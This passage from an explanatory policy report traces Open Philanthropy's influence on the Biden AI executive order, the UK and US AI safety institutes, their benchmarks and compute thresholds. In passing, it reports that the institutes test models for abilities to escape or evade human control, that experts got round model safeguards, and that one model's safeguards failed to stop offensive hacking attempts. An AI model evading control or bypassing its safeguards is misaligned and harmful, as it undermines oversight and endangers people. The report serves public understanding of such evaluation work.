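Then Sacks, no longer Trump's AI adviser, phoned the president and "derailed it", an official told Lawfare. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies down. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against signing the order.

Trump nevertheless signed an order on 2 June. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. The centre argues that the section still creates much of what a mandatory system would need. The federal government has returned to AI oversight, but apparently through voluntary cooperation rather than the compulsory reporting of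 2023.

### The case against the network

Politico's October 2023 article appeared just over two weeks before Biden signed the order. It was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

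Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that makes Zwetsloot's reply less convincing. The document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner later counted Horizon placements in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones. Neither article connects a fellow with the drafting of the executive order.

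The amounts were also ordinary by Washington standards. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, took the story as a warning about the industry's hidden influence, but noted that five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Lobbyists have to disclose whom they work for, however, while a fellow may look like any other member of a senator's staff. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, asked Politico's readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a supposedly independent foundation.

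Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the policies themselves. She told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies, not start-ups. Both effects are possible. A start-up whose models aren't advanced enough to be covered gains an advantage, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI must pay for compliance before it has OpenAI's revenue.

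Raji's argument applies better to the licensing the grantees wanted than to the reporting requirements they got. Alstott, Matheny and Paul Scharre of CNAS had all supported licensing, but filing reports costs very little compared with training a model above 10²⁶ operations. Raji also feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, but the order devoted whole sections to such problems.

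The conflict-of-interest charge concerns money as well as ideas. Dustin Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico published its article, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Moskovitz owned part of a company that federal rules would affect while his foundation supported people helping to write them. Even if everyone involved was sincere, their shared assumptions could have favoured Anthropic without anyone noticing.

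Moskovitz replied that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". These answers address personal enrichment, but some conflict remains because Moskovitz's philanthropy has more to spend if Anthropic prospers. Still, there is little sign that Anthropic's commercial interests determined what the grantees asked for. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners", while people at RAND were promoting it.

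Cruz used these connections to make a partisan case. In his letter, he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies and described the order as a plan to control speech and monitor every company even considering an AI model. In other letters that year, he suggested that fellows whose salaries were paid by outside funders were serving those funders rather than the public. The Washington Examiner repeated that charge in April 2026, but cautioned that ties to a think tank do not show that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

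By then the suspicion had spread to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which much of Open Philanthropy's AI work grew. It even reached a proposal from Trump's own staff. When Trump dropped their draft order in May 2026, a source told Lawfare that it was "just something doomers wanted", using a common insult for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

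### Did behind-the-scenes work backfire?

Some people who share Open Philanthropy's fears about AI think its approach has done harm. Muehlhauser's forum post, in which he credited quiet work with most of the concrete progress on AI risk, also encouraged people with stark views to argue for them loudly, because political will was the main thing missing. One commenter replied that the quiet work had probably done more harm than good. The commenter thought that the chip controls were feeding an arms race, that companies' voluntary safety policies had delayed real regulation, and that the executive order had polarised the subject by mixing extinction risk with more familiar political disputes. The commenter also argued that people working quietly often couldn't state their real motives, so they attached their proposals to the current government's priorities and suffered when the government changed.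 The commenter held this view tentatively, was least sure about the order, and granted that it had also done a lot of good.

The order's principles do include both safety from biological weapons and support for trade unions and racial equity, but RAND is unlikely to have chosen that combination. A Democratic president wanted to satisfy several groups at once, and a narrower order would have confirmed Raji's fear that the safety network was pushing everyone else out.

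A participant in the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a more practical criticism. Speaking for the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety laws, the participant called it "careless" to push for an order that only one party supported. The participant argued that reports alone would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, since a company could report that its model looked dangerous and release it anyway. The order was therefore useful mainly as a first step, and taking it without Republicans made the next steps harder. The participant's rule was to get some Republicans to endorse a proposal publicly before enacting it.

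Another participant replied that many people had expected Congress to do nothing, which made executive action attractive if time was short. The order had also drawn attention to safety testing, and a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them.

The order's supporters had potential Republican allies in 2023. Josh Hawley had joined Blumenthal in proposing licences for advanced AI, and Mitt Romney said at Alstott's hearing that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This only partly supports the charge of carelessness, because the Hawley and Blumenthal proposal never became law. If the alternative was to wait for Congress, the order's supporters lost very little by acting first, unless the order itself alienated Republicans.

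The executive order probably made AI safety more partisan to some extent. Trump campaigned on repealing it, and Cruz used RAND's role to present AI safety as a project of Democrats and their donors. But most of Cruz's letter continues an older quarrel over social media, and he would probably have attacked any Biden order on AI. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* argued that people were wrong to read Trump's promise of repeal as hostility to safety itself. In the LessWrong discussion, the participant from the Center for AI Policy recalled that even in 2025, Republican staffers had not objected to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the administration to take a position.

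Later events also suggest that AI had not become a settled partisan issue. In July 2025 a proposed moratorium on state AI laws collapsed after Republican senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a deal with Cruz, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. By May 2026, Kahn reported, much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI, while technology executives were urging him not to. The order seems to have been a convenient target for a reaction against Biden that was coming anyway. The main division over AI then emerged within the Republican Party, between populists and the technology industry, which would have fought mandatory rules whoever had drafted them.

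## National AI safety institutes and compute thresholds

The US AI safety institute and the compute threshold connected with Biden's order have both outlasted it. The institute is now on its third name, and the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations now appears in state law. Open Philanthropy's grantees contributed to both, though they seem to have done more to shape the institutes than to create them.

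### How the institutes began

Britain acted first, in April 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. That November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute would test models for dangerous uses such as weapons and hacking, for harms to society such as bias, for weak safeguards, and for abilities that could let them escape human control. It was not a regulator, and companies gave it access voluntarily. It could not block a release or certify a model as safe.

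The Biden administration announced its own institute the same week and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Biden directed its creation, partly to carry out Commerce's duties under the executive order. The order assigned NIST to develop tests and guidance but did not name an institute, so revoking the order did not automatically close the institute.

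### People, partners and tests

The best-known personal link is Paul Christiano, whom Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded. ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* describes the job as overseeing tests of models for national security risks, so he had real influence over the institute's work. But the institute was already five months old, and its director and chief technology officer had been in place since February. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, and his prominence as a safety researcher did not depend on the grants.

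In Britain, the personal links came earlier. Jade Leung helped run GovAI, an Open Philanthropy grantee, then worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the Taskforce in autumn 2023. By November 2025, Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI also lent staff to the department that houses the institute, and some of its former fellows and scholars later worked there.

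The Taskforce's partners had even closer ties to Open Philanthropy. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named 11 partner organisations, at least five of which were Open Philanthropy grantees: RAND, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, and ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's organisation. The others included commercial firms such as Faculty and Trail of Bits.

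The same progress report contains the best evidence that earlier field-building helped. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, who had three years' experience. By the end of October, the research team had a combined 150 years of experience. The government could not match the salaries at AI companies, and Hogarth thanked researchers who had been urging people they knew to join. He did not say who had funded them. Still, the government needed safety researchers within months, so it had to hire people who were already trained, and Open Philanthropy had been paying to train safety researchers since 2015.

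Coefficient Giving's most checkable claim is that national institutes adopted two sets of test questions, Cybench for hacking skills and LAB-Bench for practical biology. The institutes' own documents confirm this. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American half used Cybench and part of LAB-Bench.

LAB-Bench was a sensible choice because models already did about as well as experts on many textbook questions, so a slightly higher score on those would have revealed little about danger. LAB-Bench covers tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and reading tables in research papers, and it had scores from PhD-level biologists for comparison. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables. With software tools, it beat them at interpreting and manipulating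 DNA and protein sequences.

US AISI also measured Claude's safeguards with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers at the Center for AI Safety helped to create. At least three of the four public datasets in its half of the tests therefore had some connection to an Open Philanthropy grantee. The following month, US AISI and UK AISI used LAB-Bench again on OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute reports that the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office later ran Cybench on two models with downloadable weights in a joint exercise.

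This influence is modest, but the evidence for it is better than the evidence for influence on the chip controls or the order. The US institute was small and had only limited access to each model before release, so it needed tests that were ready to use. It could have found others, though perhaps not ones with an expert baseline. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In 2026 the US body used a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, to measure how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could build working attacks on software. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on a chemistry test made by Scale AI, a commercial company.

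### Would governments have founded them anyway?

Britain and the United States would probably have set up their AI safety institutes without Open Philanthropy's grants. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and was planning an international summit, while Biden needed a body to do the testing work in his executive order. Both were responding to ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* counts Singapore as a third country that set up a testing body in 2023. Japan followed in early 2024, and South Korea and Canada later that year, with no Open Philanthropy grantee playing an obvious role in any of them.

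These other countries are weaker evidence than they look that Britain would have built its institute without help, because most of them were following the British example. The Taskforce and its summit colleagues had met ministers or senior officials from more than 30 countries before the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* already listed the United States and Singapore as partners on launch day. The later institutes show only that other governments were easy to persuade once Britain had tried the idea.

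Without the grants, Britain would probably have hired more slowly and relied more on ordinary cybersecurity firms. It might also have paid less attention to loss of control, an unusual concern for a government in 2023 and a speciality of Redwood, Apollo and ARC Evals. Berger's claim that policymakers would have been slower to act without Open Philanthropy's field-building fits the British institute better than the executive order. The grants probably affected the American institute less, and mostly after it was founded.

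### What survived the new names

In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with freedom of speech. Its stated priorities no longer included bias, which the 2023 plan had listed as something to test for. Most of its other work continued. The institute has since published research on how AI models persuade people, and it still tests for abilities that models would need to evade human control.

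The AI Security Institute's recent findings cover much of the original agenda. It reports that some models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Safeguards have improved. For some kinds of request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier. But they found weaknesses in every system they tested. In 2026 the institute found that leading models with downloadable weights matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

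The institute also has lasting political support. In 2023 Sunak's government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until 2030, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Two Labour prime ministers have kept it going, and one of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, used to be Sunak's AI adviser. But the institute remains a research body without legal powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

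The American body has changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it, in NIST's wording, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The administration's AI plan that July gave it many security tasks, and Jessica Ji of CSET warned in a commentary published by CSET's data project, ETO (2025), that it might struggle to do them all. CAISI also kept working with its British counterpart. Their joint evaluation of Kimi K3, published by CAISI in 2026, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

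CAISI's leadership and independence have suffered. The Washington Post reported that the administration forced out Collin Burns in April 2026, after less than a week as director, because Burns had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was in conflict with. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, relays the Post's account and adds that CAISI had no central role when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June.

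By late October the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

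The United States kept a team that can test models but lost most of the public results that let outsiders check its work. Burns's removal also shows that influence is vulnerable when it depends on people. A background in the small world of AI safety helped candidates get government jobs in 2023, but by 2026 they could lose the job because of a link to one company in that world.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the body in law and authorise its funding. Congress had allowed the original institute up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain was spending.

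### How a compute threshold works

Governments also needed a way to decide which models deserved attention. A compute threshold does this by counting the arithmetic used to train a model. For most language models, a good estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

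6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta trained the model with almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but 38% of the US executive order's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the US threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

The Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also required owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold for models. Real training runs often reach only about 40% of full speed, so the hardware rule covered any cluster that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower,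 at 10²³ operations.

### How thresholds spread

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model and reduce its risks | Duties began August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, with the heaviest on developers that have over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
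| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |

Open Philanthropy's grantees did much of the early research behind compute thresholds. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train leading systems had been doubling about every six months since around 2010. Several of them founded Epoch AI that year to continue the work, and lawmakers can use its data to see which models would exceed a given threshold. In July 2023, GovAI's Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which discussed compute as a practical way to define the models that rules should cover.

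The EU agreed its threshold in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed the order. It probably drew on the same research as the US rather than copying the American number, because its threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal role. Experts on both sides of the Atlantic were discussing compute at the time. Under the AI Act, a company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

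The clearest evidence of a grantee's role in Europe concerns GovAI and dates from after the EU had set its compute threshold. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving is one of its main funders. It reports that Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the code of practice that explains how companies can meet their duties for the riskiest models. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's research centre on questions about the Act's scope. GovAI therefore had formal roles in applying the threshold, whatever part it played in choosing it.

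American states seem to have copied their threshold from the order. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's phrase. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had used the same number and phrase. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of an Open Philanthropy grantee, the Center for AI Safety. Two of the bill's other sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, but the Center's arm did not. Sponsoring a bill doesn't show who chose its threshold, and by then legislators could take one from the order.

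If RAND supplied the order's compute threshold, it influenced laws in two states with many AI companies, long after Trump removed the threshold from federal policy. The grants deserve much less credit for those laws if officials had already chosen the number.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. The relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model without much more training by using better data or by letting it use tools and reason for longer. A fixed threshold may therefore miss dangerous models and include harmless ones. Hooker preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the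 field changes and combined with other measures of risk. Cohere builds AI models and had an interest in the outcome, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at GovAI, had defended such thresholds two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy and proposed it only as a first filter. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, outsiders can check the figure to some extent, and measuring it costs little. Tests of a model's actual abilities are more informative but come later and cost more. Heim and Koessler therefore argued that governments should use compute to choose which models to examine, then decide what the developer must do based on the results.

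This answers the half of Hooker's objection that concerns harmless models above the compute threshold, since their developers only do some unnecessary paperwork. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the tests that were supposed to correct the threshold's errors, so the remaining dispute is about how often that will happen.

That has since become more likely. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the big Llama model on most of its benchmarks, but under the EU's rule only the Llama model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

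Much of a model's ability now also comes from the compute it uses after training, when it works through a problem at length. Standard tests limit this compute, and the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving. Two models with the same training compute can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on how much compute their users give them to run.

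Meanwhile, more and more models exceed the fixed compute thresholds. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast for GovAI in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Thresholds meant for a handful of exceptional models would then cover a large part of the industry, while still missing efficient models that fall below them.

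Lawmakers have tried to adapt. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Neither change addresses a model like V3, which is efficient from the start. The EU can handle that case better because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, but it first has to find out that the model is dangerous. That requires the kind of testing the institutes do, and most of the US results are no longer public.
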